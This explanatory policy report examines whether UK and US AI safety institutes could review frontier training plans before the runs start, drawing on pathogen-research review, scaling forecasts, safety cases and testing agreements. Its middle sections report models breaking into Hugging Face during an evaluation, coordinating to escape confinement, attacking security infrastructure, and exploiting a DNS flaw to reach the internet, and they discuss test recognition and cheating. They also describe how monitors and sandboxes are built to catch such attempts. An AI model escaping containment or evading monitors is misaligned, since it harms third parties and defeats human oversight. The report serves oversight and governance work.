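# Could government AI safety institutes review frontier training plans before the runs begin?

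## What are the government AI institutes, and what is review before an experiment begins?

Government AI institutes are public bodies whose technical staff test advanced AI models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. Two of them, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models from the leading developers before public release. They mainly test frontier models, which are models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, and they usually receive them when training is finished or nearly finished.

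Some other fields require review of dangerous work before it begins. For certain experiments with pathogens, scientists must first submit a plan, and another body decides whether the work may go ahead or whether the state will fund it. A similar arrangement for AI would have an institute judge a company's plan for a training run (one planned, continuous use of computing power to create or improve a model) before the run begins, a task neither government built its institute to do.

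### AISI, CAISI and their counterparts

The British government set up AISI in 2023, at first as a task force. When its chair arrived that June, its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, had one AI researcher, the chair recalled in UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024). The task force became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley Park summit where 28 countries signed a declaration on AI safety. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers, and in February 2025 it became the AI Security Institute. Its founding purpose was to inform policymakers. The government at the time thought that early or sweeping regulation could damage innovation and had introduced no AI legislation, but it wanted its own measurements of the risk.

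The US Commerce Department announced its institute in the same month, after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. It placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and standards but does not regulate. The institute has been called CAISI since June 2025. It serves as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing, joint research and best practice on commercial AI, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that remained unreleased. Specialists from other parts of government can take part through a task force that CAISI convenes.

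The staff mostly run experiments on finished or nearly finished models. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before the institute changed its name, describes four kinds of test. The least resource-intensive are sets of questions in a dangerous field, which software grades against an expert's marking scheme. In agent tests, the model receives tools and a longer task, such as breaking into a practice computer system to find a hidden "flag". Domain experts also probe models by hand, which gives more depth but less breadth. In human studies, people attempt a task with the model's help, and researchers compare them with people using only existing tools such as internet search. A light automated round takes one to two weeks including the report, while the most thorough tests can take several weeks. Even so, UK AISI thought the science was too new for such tests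 to certify that a system is safe, which matters for any proposal to make the institutes licensing bodies.

Several other countries have set up similar bodies. Japan opened an AI safety institute inside its Information-technology Promotion Agency in February 2024, and Singapore gave the role to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University in May 2024. South Korea and Canada launched theirs that November, the Korean one within a state electronics research institute and the Canadian one within the industry ministry. UK AISI had announced a partnership with the Canadian body in May to share expertise and exchange staff. France created its institute, INESIA, in early 2025 to coordinate existing state laboratories and agencies, and India announced one in January 2025 that spreads its work across universities and other partners. The European Union's AI Office differs from these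 institutes in having a law to enforce.

### From plan to release

Before training a frontier model, the developer's researchers choose its size, the mix of data and the amount of computing power to use, usually after smaller trial runs. They rely on scaling laws, which are observed patterns in how models tend to become more capable when trained with more computing power. A training plan is a document, written before the run, that sets out these choices along with the run's purpose, the capabilities the developer expects and the safeguards it intends to use.

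Pretraining comes next and is usually the broadest stage. The model learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data, over weeks or months, on many thousands of chips. The developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model that its staff can run and test. The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and the training process adjusts it according to a score. Around this point developers also train the model to refuse harmful requests. In practice, developers go back, repeat stages and start new runs from old checkpoints, so one product may come out of several runs. The company's staff then use the model, sometimes well before anyone outside does. Public release comes last, though updates to the released model can lead to more training.

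The institutes normally first test a model between the later stages of training and release, which they call pre-deployment evaluation, and they test again after release. In *Early lessons*, UK AISI described testing at intervals over a model's whole life as a more sophisticated approach for the future. One test would take place when a model still in training outperforms the previous best. The institute would then be involved much sooner, and the developer could still halt the run if the result was bad. But this kind of testing still requires a checkpoint. Someone reviewing a training plan has no new model to examine, only the developer's description and any evidence from earlier or smaller models about what the next one will be like.

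### A review that controls money

In prospective review, someone other than the proposer examines a planned activity before it starts, and the result can change or stop it. The review of research on dangerous pathogens is a well-documented example, but an awkward one to copy.

In two studies published in 2012, researchers modified the H5N1 bird flu virus until it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for humans in respiratory disease research. Supporters valued learning which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics feared that the work could lead to an accident or show someone how to make a weapon. The US government paused funding for certain experiments of this type in October 2014. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) lifted its pause in 2017, when it adopted a review system known as P3CO, for "potential pandemic pathogen care and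 oversight".

HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) defines a potential pandemic pathogen as one that is likely to be highly transmissible, to spread widely and uncontrollably among humans, and to be highly virulent. Such a pathogen is "enhanced" if it results from increasing a pathogen's transmissibility or virulence. The definition excludes strains found in nature and the products of surveillance and vaccine development.

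A funding agency, such as the National Institutes of Health (NIH), first had independent experts judge whether the proposal was good science. If the agency was considering funding the proposal and reasonably anticipated that the work would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen, it had to refer the proposal to the department. There a group with members from fields including biosafety, law, ethics and public health examined a risk-benefit analysis and a plan for reducing the risks. The group applied eight criteria, which required, among other things, that the potential benefits justify the risks, that no safer method could answer the same question equally well, and that the laboratory had shown it could do the work safely and respond to accidents. The group recommended against funding any proposal that failed one of the eight. It could recommend accepting other proposals outright, or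 on condition that the scientists modify certain experiments or add safeguards. The funding agency then decided whether to fund the work, wrote any conditions into the award and had to make sure the laboratory followed them.

Formally, then, the reviewers only advised. The record suggests that their advice carried real weight, though it is a very short record. ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, a page by the HHS agency for emergency preparedness, lists four projects in all:

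| Referred | Project | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | How H7N9 bird flu might evolve airborne transmission | Funded, with changes to raise the benefits and lower the risks |
| 2018 | Transmissibility of bird flu viruses in mammals | Funded, with changes of the same kind |
| 2019 | A network of influenza research centres | Enhanced-pathogen part refused, the rest funded |
| 2024 | A proposal that consisted mainly of enhanced-pathogen work | Refused; the agency funded no part of it |

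None of the four went ahead as first proposed, which counts in favour of the review. The two from 2018 are odd examples of review in advance, however, because the department was deciding whether to restart work that the government had once approved. Both had passed peer review in 2013 and received funding, but the 2014 pause then forced the scientists to spend the money on other work.

Four cases in about seven years may mean that such experiments are rare or that agencies did not refer everything they should have, and outsiders could not easily tell which. In 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, asked HHS to adopt standard terms so that staff would identify the relevant proposals consistently. It also asked the department to tell the public more about who took part in the review and how they applied the criteria. GAO's *High Risk Research*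 (2026) reports that HHS had done neither by December 2025.

By then, a government-wide policy from 2024 was due to replace the framework. But according to ASPR's *Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight Framework*, an executive order of 5 May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace that policy too. In June 2025 NIH suspended funding for projects involving dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new and more harmful traits. The U.S. Government issued the replacement policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, on 20 July 2026.

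The new policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Work that could fall into that category goes to a single independent review body, which should make its recommendation within 90 days where practicable. Under P3CO, reviewers asked whether a dangerous experiment was worth its risk. The new body must instead establish that a proposal falls outside the banned category, although it still receives an assessment of risks and benefits. Scientists must state in writing how they have classified their own proposals, and the body may randomly audit up to a quarter of each year's negative statements, which partly addresses the concern that some cases are never referred. The ban does not cover purely computational research, including the development of models and software, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns.

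Agencies have until 18 October 2026, 90 days after the policy was issued, to establish the review body. Research already flagged as potentially dangerous stays on hold until the body and the detailed guidance exist, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). As of early October 2026, the old review has ended and the new one is not yet due.

### A review that rests on law

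Britain handles the riskiest work with genetically modified organisms differently, under the *Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014*, which apply no matter who funds the research. They cover "contained use", which means any activity, even storage, that uses physical barriers or other controls to keep the organism out of the environment. According to their explanatory text, the Regulations apply only in England, Scotland and Wales.

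A schedule to the 2014 Regulations sorts the work into four classes by risk: none or negligible, low, moderate and high. Each class has a matching level of containment. Much of the work is in class 1, where individual activities need no notification, as *What work with GMOs requires notification?* explains on behalf of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of safety at work. Laboratories must notify work in class 2 and above. Work in classes 3 and 4 also needs the competent authority's written consent before it begins, under regulation 11, *Notification of class 3 or class 4 contained use*. HSE handles the applications and has ten working days to acknowledge each one, but an acknowledgement is not permission to begin.

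The same default applies to containment measures. A laboratory may ask to leave out one of the measures for its class if its risk assessment justifies the omission, but HSE's *How do I notify?* requires the full level of containment until the laboratory has agreement in writing. A delay by the regulator therefore never loosens the safeguards. The Regulations are enforced under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which allows inspectors to order dangerous work to stop and makes a breach a criminal offence.

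### The five parts of a prospective review

Despite their differences, the American and British systems follow the same basic steps. A trigger determines which work needs review. The proposer makes a submission, the reviewers judge it against criteria, and someone makes a decision that binds the proposer. Follow-up then checks that the work matches what the reviewers approved.

| Part | P3CO framework (US, 2017) | Consent for contained use (UK, 2014) |
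|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The agency reasonably anticipates work with an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen | The work falls in class 3 or class 4 |
| Submission | Risk-benefit analysis and plan to reduce the risks | Notification with the information that the Regulations list |
| Criteria | Eight, all of which the proposal must meet | Containment that protects human health and the environment |
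| Binding decision | The agency grants or refuses money after the department's advice | Written consent, without which the work is unlawful |
| Follow-up | The agency enforces the terms of the award | Inspectors enforce the law |

Deciding whether an experiment needs review is hard because someone must predict the properties of an organism that does not yet exist. Under the 2026 American policy, an experiment has "the potential" for a bad outcome if people with the relevant expertise would expect that outcome with a non-trivial likelihood. An outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count. This standard is sensible where experts broadly agree about the biology, but less useful where they disagree or have often been surprised.

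Follow-up exists partly to deal with such surprises. Under the 2026 policy, the scientist's institution must re-examine an approved project at least once a year. If the work turns out to meet the definition of dangerous research, the scientist must stop it immediately and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. Training runs could be followed up in a similar way, by comparing the model with the plan at each checkpoint.

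The largest difference between the two systems is how their decisions are enforced. P3CO worked because the government was funding the research and could refuse to. Its successor extends that leverage considerably. An institution that takes federal money for the life sciences must also report risky work funded from other sources, and violations can make it ineligible for federal life-sciences funds for up to five years. Yet laboratories that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures, and according to a footnote in the U.S. Government policy, stopping such research at every American organisation would require further legislation.

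Companies pay for almost all frontier training with revenue and investors' money, so an institute would have no grant to withhold. A copy of P3CO for AI could have expert reviewers and well-chosen criteria and still be unable to stop a run. The British rule avoids this problem because it binds anyone who does the work. To review training plans with the same effect, an institute would need a similar law or an agreement that the company had chosen to sign.

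## Could a reviewer judge a frontier training run from its plan?

Reviewing a training plan would involve two judgements. The first is a forecast of what the model will be able to do when training ends, which nobody can yet make reliably for dangerous skills. The second is more like a safety inspection of whether the developer can keep the model inside its own computers during training, see what it is doing and stop it quickly. A reviewer could check much of this before the run begins, provided that the developer allows tests of the equipment rather than only sending a document. The inspection became more urgent than the forecast in July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, attacked another company during a test.

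### What a training plan would contain

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models "as appropriate, before and during training", and to share with trusted bodies such as their home governments the details that were too sensitive to publish. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, worked out what keeping that promise might involve. Before a run, a company could disclose:

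- the dates on which it expects training to begin and end
- the compute it expects to use, in FLOP (floating-point operations, the single steps of arithmetic that chips perform)
- the pretraining data, including whether they contain biological sequences and how the company guards against tampering
- the capabilities it expects, and whether they come near any risk threshold
- how staff will watch for new capabilities and risks during training
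- the location, owner, power source and size of the computing clusters
- physical, personnel and computer security
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how many weeks

Belfield argues that the extra paperwork would be small, because any developer would already have most of this information before starting such an expensive run. The objection about commercial secrets is harder to dismiss. Readers could infer likely launch dates from training dates and costs from compute, and a description of the data could help someone suing over copyright. Belfield proposes weighing each item separately and giving the full details only to a government where publication would do too much damage.

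Several items in a plan are useful mainly because a reviewer can check them against one another. Dates, compute, data and expected capability should be in proportion, and the reviewer can ask about any mismatch. A common approximation puts the compute for pretraining at 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For a hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens, the estimate is 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company has 50,000 chips and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, pretraining should take about 52 days. If the plan reserved the same chips for five months, the company would need to explain the extra time.

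The idea of assessing a model before it exists predates Belfield's list. In October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) collected practices that companies were already using or researchers were considering, and made none of them compulsory. Companies would assess risks before development, because a dangerous model can do harm if it is stolen or leaked, even if the company never releases it. They would set risk thresholds in advance, with lower "buffer" thresholds to make them act early, and prepare to pause if they reached a threshold without the agreed safeguards. They would also inform the authorities when they reached a threshold and again before release, but no government was given the job of approving a run.

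Belfield's list suits pretraining better than reinforcement learning. It has an entry for pretraining data but none for the tasks a model will train on, the tools it will have or the networks those tools can reach. Its security entry covers protection against theft and sabotage, but a reviewer in 2026 would also want to know how the developer will contain the model.

A plan should also describe the model's basic design. In September 2026, Kahn reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* that some AI safety experts were alarmed by a method OpenAI had used to make Astra, its new flagship model, more efficient. They feared the method would cause people to lose the ability to monitor AI agents' reasoning sooner. Developers settle much of a model's design before training, so a reviewer with the plan could raise this objection while the design was still fairly easy to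 change. A reviewer who first tests the finished model can only advise against releasing it.

### Forecasting what the model will be able to do

Developers can forecast one thing fairly well, which is how accurately a model will predict text. A typical scaling law for pretraining has this form:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, the average penalty for the model's errors in predicting the next token, so lower is better. N and D are again the numbers of parameters and tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data were, because text is never fully predictable. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from limited data. Researchers estimate the constants E, A, B, a and b by fitting the formula to a series of smaller runs, then put in the N and D of the planned run to predict its loss.

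Suppose E is 1.70 and, for a company's current model, the size term is 0.10 and the data term is 0.15, so the loss is 1.95. If a and b are both 0.3, a tenfold increase in N or D halves the corresponding term, because 10^0.3 is about 2. A model ten times larger, trained on ten times the data, would have a loss of about 1.83 and take a hundred times the compute to train.

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before their models pass agreed thresholds, and that the industry set those thresholds using perplexity alongside other evaluations, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Perplexity is another way of expressing loss. It equals e to the power L, where L is the loss calculated with natural logarithms, and is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token. In the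 example above, it falls from 7.0 to 6.2.

A reviewer cannot tell from that fall in loss whether the new model can break into a hospital's computers. Loss is an average over a wide variety of text, very little of which concerns software exploits, so a model could become much better at writing exploits while the average barely moved. Difficult attacks also need many steps to go right. If a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the task in 12% of attempts. At 95% per step it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%. Gradual improvement on each step can therefore take a model from failing most attempts at a task to completing most of them.

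The formula also covers only pretraining, and models gain much of their skill in using tools later. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has acknowledged that perplexity misses improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between laboratories, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time, but it calculated the figures on internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

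OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives some idea of the errors to expect, since its staff had trouble judging even models that already existed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that the company trained for long tasks and gave to a limited number of employees. The employees saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed, and OpenAI suspended access.

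OpenAI took weeks to classify its model Astra, using tests that would not have been available to someone reviewing the training plan. On 7 August the company decided that Astra might have reached "Critical", its highest level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra had a perfect score on a public test of exploit writing, but OpenAI's staff worried that material from the test had got into the training data, so they built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Experts also tested the model against a hardened browser and operating system. The company confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

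Even tests of a finished model can understate what it can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European legal requirements, treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what people may later get a model to do.

Belfield accepts that prediction will be imperfect and therefore asks for monitoring during training. The plan should still include a forecast. The reviewer can use the top of the developer's forecast range to decide how strong the safeguards should be, and can require a halt if a checkpoint exceeds it. But it would be rash to approve a run mainly because the developer expects a harmless model.

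### The attack on Hugging Face and the August restart

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were running ExploitGym, an evaluation in which models try to exploit security flaws, when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The company's staff discovered that models were coordinating to escape their own confinement, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that scrutinises OpenAI's restructuring. Concern about training had long centred on what would happen after someone released or stole the model, but this attack involved neither. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the attack that the company should not rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI also turned the hardest ExploitGym tasks into a test of whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing its assigned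 work. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, tried to do so in 56% of tests without its production safeguards, and Astra in none, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI had been monitoring the activities it considered riskiest, which were its frontier RL runs and its staff's use of its models, but not every run in which a model could use tools. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August 2026, describes how the company responded. Staff immediately suspended research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed each workload to decide which could resume. OpenAI also stopped RL training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and held back its largest planned RL run for longer.

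The new safeguards included stronger sandboxes (closed environments where a model can run code) and network controls designed so that the failure of one component would not open a path to the internet. Automated detectors now examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it covers (inference means running a model rather than adjusting it).

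The large run restarted on 28 August, and OpenAI disclosed this four days later. Most of the safeguards it relied on were equipment or rules for staff. Before the run resumed, a visiting inspector could have tried to get out of the sandbox, set off an alarm and timed the response.

There is no public sign that a government inspector checked the evidence before the restart. OpenAI's posts of 18 August and 1 September name no government body that saw it. In the first, the company said it intended to involve external organisations as its approach developed, which suggests that outside involvement in such decisions was still mostly a plan. OpenAI may have briefed officials privately. But Not For Private Gain attributes the decision on how quickly to resume training and evaluation to the company's employees, and adds that state attorneys general had secured commitments from OpenAI about this type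 of decision. Such commitments may help to hold the company to account afterwards, which is different from having someone check the evidence first.

The case for an outside check grew stronger within weeks. On 20 September a model in training exploited a misconfiguration of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, to gain limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI has not said that this was the run it restarted in August, but it had just spent weeks strengthening its network isolation, and a model still found a gap. An outside reviewer might have missed the gap too, especially one who had read a description of the network without testing it.

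By November OpenAI had concluded that developers should train frontier models without live internet access. It described having teams of its strongest models try to escape its training environment so that staff could find the weak points. IT之家 also reported a central control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, a claim a reviewer could test by timing the cutoff.

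### Safety cases as a condition for training

On 28 September, eight days after the DNS escape, OpenAI published guidelines under which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a specific activity is acceptably safe in a specific setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counted training as part of development.

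For an RL run, the main claim might be that the model will cause no serious harm outside the training environment. The argument could be that the model has no route out, that monitors would notice any attempt to escape, and that staff could stop the run in time. Each part needs evidence, such as the results of attempts to break out of the sandbox.

OpenAI's guidelines follow this pattern, with requirements for training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of them. Developers should repair training tasks that reward cheating and keep tamper-proof records of the agents' activity. They should also track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set limits on this that would block the run if exceeded. The guidelines cover only RL training, not use inside the company or public release.

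OpenAI's approval process is strict for a company policy. Once the safety case exists, another team member writes a dissent report looking for flaws in it, and the training team must respond, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. Internal oversight bodies can see the case, and auditors should have enough access to check its claims. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and their research may depend on the run going ahead.

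Some criticisms of safety cases would also apply to a government review. Feakins and colleagues object that most safety cases for AI concentrate on deployment. Aircraft engineers, they point out, rely on careful decisions made throughout an aeroplane's design to call it safe, not merely on the fact that it did not crash in tests. On this view, a safety case for training is an improvement, but a separate case for each stage could still miss problems that run from one stage to the next. They want developers to weigh the dangers of a new design before building it, such as one that performs better but hides more of the model's reasoning. Experts later raised much the same worry about Astra.

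Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what its writers already believed. They connect this with an objection from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that writing such cases harms people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. An employee whose job is to argue that a run is safe, while thousands of expensive chips sit idle, has a strong incentive to look only for evidence that supports that conclusion. OpenAI's dissent report is a sensible remedy, and an outside reviewer should probably read it before the safety case.

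Some published cases also have a gap in their logic. Feakins and colleagues cite one that claims a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack and offers evidence, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. The same mistake would be easy to make about containment. Suppose that testers attack a sandbox for a week and fail to get out. Unless the testers are at least as capable as the model will be at the end of training, their failure doesn't show that the model will stay inside. The inspection therefore depends on the forecast of the model's capabilities, which is a good reason to repeat the tests with later checkpoints.

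A reviewer would also need a standard for how much evidence is enough, because without one each company would in effect decide that for itself. OpenAI has called for international standards that define high-quality evidence and named CAISI among the institutions that could help, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

### Which runs would need review

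The simplest trigger for review is compute, because a developer knows the figure in advance. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed that companies notify the government of planned runs above a compute threshold. A common choice of threshold was 10²⁶ FLOP. Later, companies would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need approval, as some biological experiments and rocket launches do. Belfield acknowledged that capability would be a more direct trigger, but noted that people often discover a model's capabilities only after training it. The scheme assumed that a few companies would each carry out one or two frontier runs a year.

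That assumption holds less well for RL. If a company puts a very capable model through ten RL runs of 10²⁵ FLOP each, no run reaches the threshold, although each starts from a model that may already be dangerous. Adding up all the compute behind a model would close this loophole, but then every small experiment on a large model would need review. There could be many such experiments. After the July attack, OpenAI had many separate research workloads to examine, and on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Some RL may also continue more or less indefinitely as new tasks arrive, with no obvious start date by which to finish a review.

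Another possibility is to run checks at regular intervals of compute. An early version of OpenAI's rules called for tests of dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to a forum post, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. (Effective compute also accounts for improvements in training methods.) Another post, *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, gives a reason to keep the intervals short. It cites evidence that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. Some other change in risk might need only a threefold increase or less, and wide intervals could miss it.

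Neither trigger would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because it happened during an evaluation, which can take place when no training run is under way. OpenAI afterwards adopted a more promising rule, which requires monitoring for all RL training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. The rule depends on what the existing model can do and what it will have access to, and a reviewer can establish both beforehand. Compute could remain the trigger for pretraining, where there is no existing model to test.

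A government that copied this rule would need its own way of measuring capability, since "at least as capable as Sol" is a comparison with one company's product. To avoid receiving more submissions than it could review, it could let one approval cover a series of runs that use the same sandbox, monitors and types of task, up to a stated level of capability. The company would need a new approval to change any of these. This would also suit continuous RL, because the limits would apply even if no one could say when the run had begun. However, the reviewer would rely on the company to notice and admit that it had gone outside the limits.

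### An invented submission

A hypothetical developer, Alder, wants to make an existing model better at programming. It plans a six-week reinforcement learning run that would use 20,000 chips and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Thousands of copies of the model would work in sandboxes without live internet access on 200,000 tasks, some of which involve finding security flaws. The table applies the five parts of a prospective review to Alder's plan.

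| Part | Alder's case | What the reviewer could verify | What the reviewer must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A highly capable starting model will use tools | The starting model's test results and the list of tools | That Alder is not running something similar elsewhere |
| Submission | Plan, safety case and dissent report | Whether dates, chips and compute agree; a random sample of tasks | That Alder has left out nothing important |
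| Criteria | No way out, full monitoring, a stop within one minute | Attempts to escape, staged violations and a stop drill | That a stronger model will not find what the testers missed |
| Binding decision | Approval with an automatic halt at a set test score | That the halt works on the actual training system | That the score reflects the model's real ability |
| Follow-up | A new checkpoint and the activity records every week | Whether the checkpoint and records match the plan | That the monitors recorded everything that mattered |

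The reviewer first checks whether the plan accounts for the cluster's full capacity. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second each, Alder's chips could perform about 2.9 × 10²⁵ operations in six weeks. Training would use 2 × 10²⁵, and monitoring at OpenAI's estimated rate would use at most another 0.4 × 10²⁵, which leaves about a sixth of the capacity unexplained. Idle time may explain all of it, but the reviewer needs to know if Alder is planning a second experiment on the same chips.

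Next, the reviewer's team runs tests on site. It lets the starting model attack its own sandbox and tries every route that ordinary software might use to reach the outside, including name look-ups of the kind that failed at OpenAI. The team then stages 300 violations to test the monitors. If the monitors catch all 300, a standard statistical rule lets the reviewer be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about 1% of violations like these. If the real run produced 2,000 attempts, as many as 20 could still go undetected. The estimate also doesn't cover kinds of violation that the team did not stage.

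Alder forecasts that the model's success rate on a private set of hacking tasks will rise from 40% to between 50% and 65%. The reviewer has no good way to confirm this, so it approves the run on the condition that training halts if any checkpoint scores above 65%. Training may then resume only after the team has repeated the escape tests with that checkpoint. The reviewer keeps the hacking tasks secret from Alder so that they cannot enter the training data. A model that recognised the test might still score lower than it could, so the reviewer also requires a halt after any real attempt to escape, whatever the score.

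In the fourth week a checkpoint scores 68%. Training stops, and in testing the checkpoint gets out of the sandbox through a shared storage service that the starting model had failed to exploit. Alder fixes the vulnerability, the team tests again, and the run continues nine days late.

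## What do AI companies show the institutes today, and can they refuse?

Alder's reviewer received a plan, a safety case and a new checkpoint every week. Real developers give the institutes much less. They usually supply a model shortly before release, often with some of its safeguards removed, and the institutes' staff test it for a few days to several weeks. The arrangement is voluntary, so a company can refuse. Anthropic did so in September 2026, when it launched its model Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first.

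### What the agreements cover

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the institute now called CAISI. The institute would receive major new models from both companies before and after release, and would work with them to study how to test for dangers and reduce them. A memorandum of understanding states what the parties intend to do and usually is not legally enforceable.

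CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. According to NIST, these built on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to reflect directives from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that a spokesperson confirmed the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda.

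In June 2025, the Commerce Department gave CAISI tasks that included making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The 2026 agreements also support testing in classified environments, because some of the most useful questions about weapons are secret and officials could not type them into a company's ordinary systems.

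NIST adds that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. If a model refuses to explain how to make a toxin, the tester learns that the refusal training works on that question, but not whether the model could answer it correctly. Someone who later breaks the safeguards, or steals the model and retrains it, could get that answer, so testing a model without its safeguards gives a better idea of the worst case.

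The companies appear to have few obligations beyond providing access. NIST's announcement mentions no minimum testing period and no promise to delay a release or act on what the testers find. It describes the improvements companies make to their products as voluntary.

A day before CAISI's announcement, according to Axios, reports emerged that the Trump administration might require advance clearance of new models. But the executive order that the president signed on 2 June asked departments to design a voluntary framework for early government access and a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. Representative Andy Ogles described the order this way at a congressional hearing, transcribed in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026).

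AISI depends on companies' consent too, and its access was uncertain from the start. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, companies agreed to testing before release. By the following year, a House of Commons committee was worried by reports that AISI could not get access to some of the models, according to Computer Weekly. The committee linked the problem to AISI's lack of power to compel companies, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. Things then improved, and in May 2026 a minister told Parliament that AISI had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, Westminster Brief records.

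### What the testers found, and what companies changed

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that AISI had tested more than 30 models from leading companies by 28 April 2026. CAISI has counted more than 40 evaluations, but one model may go through several, so the two figures aren't comparable. Neither shows how long the testers had with each model or how often a company changed something afterwards.

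The length of access limits what testers can conclude. In *Early lessons*, UK AISI described a pilot system in which a worrying or surprising result from light automated testing leads to more intensive testing. The testers then add elicitation, which means getting the best performance they can out of a model by rewriting instructions, giving it better tools or training it further. Two weeks of access may therefore be enough to discover a jump in capability but not to investigate it. At the time, UK AISI thought it was a long way from being able to claim that its tests showed the most a determined user might achieve.

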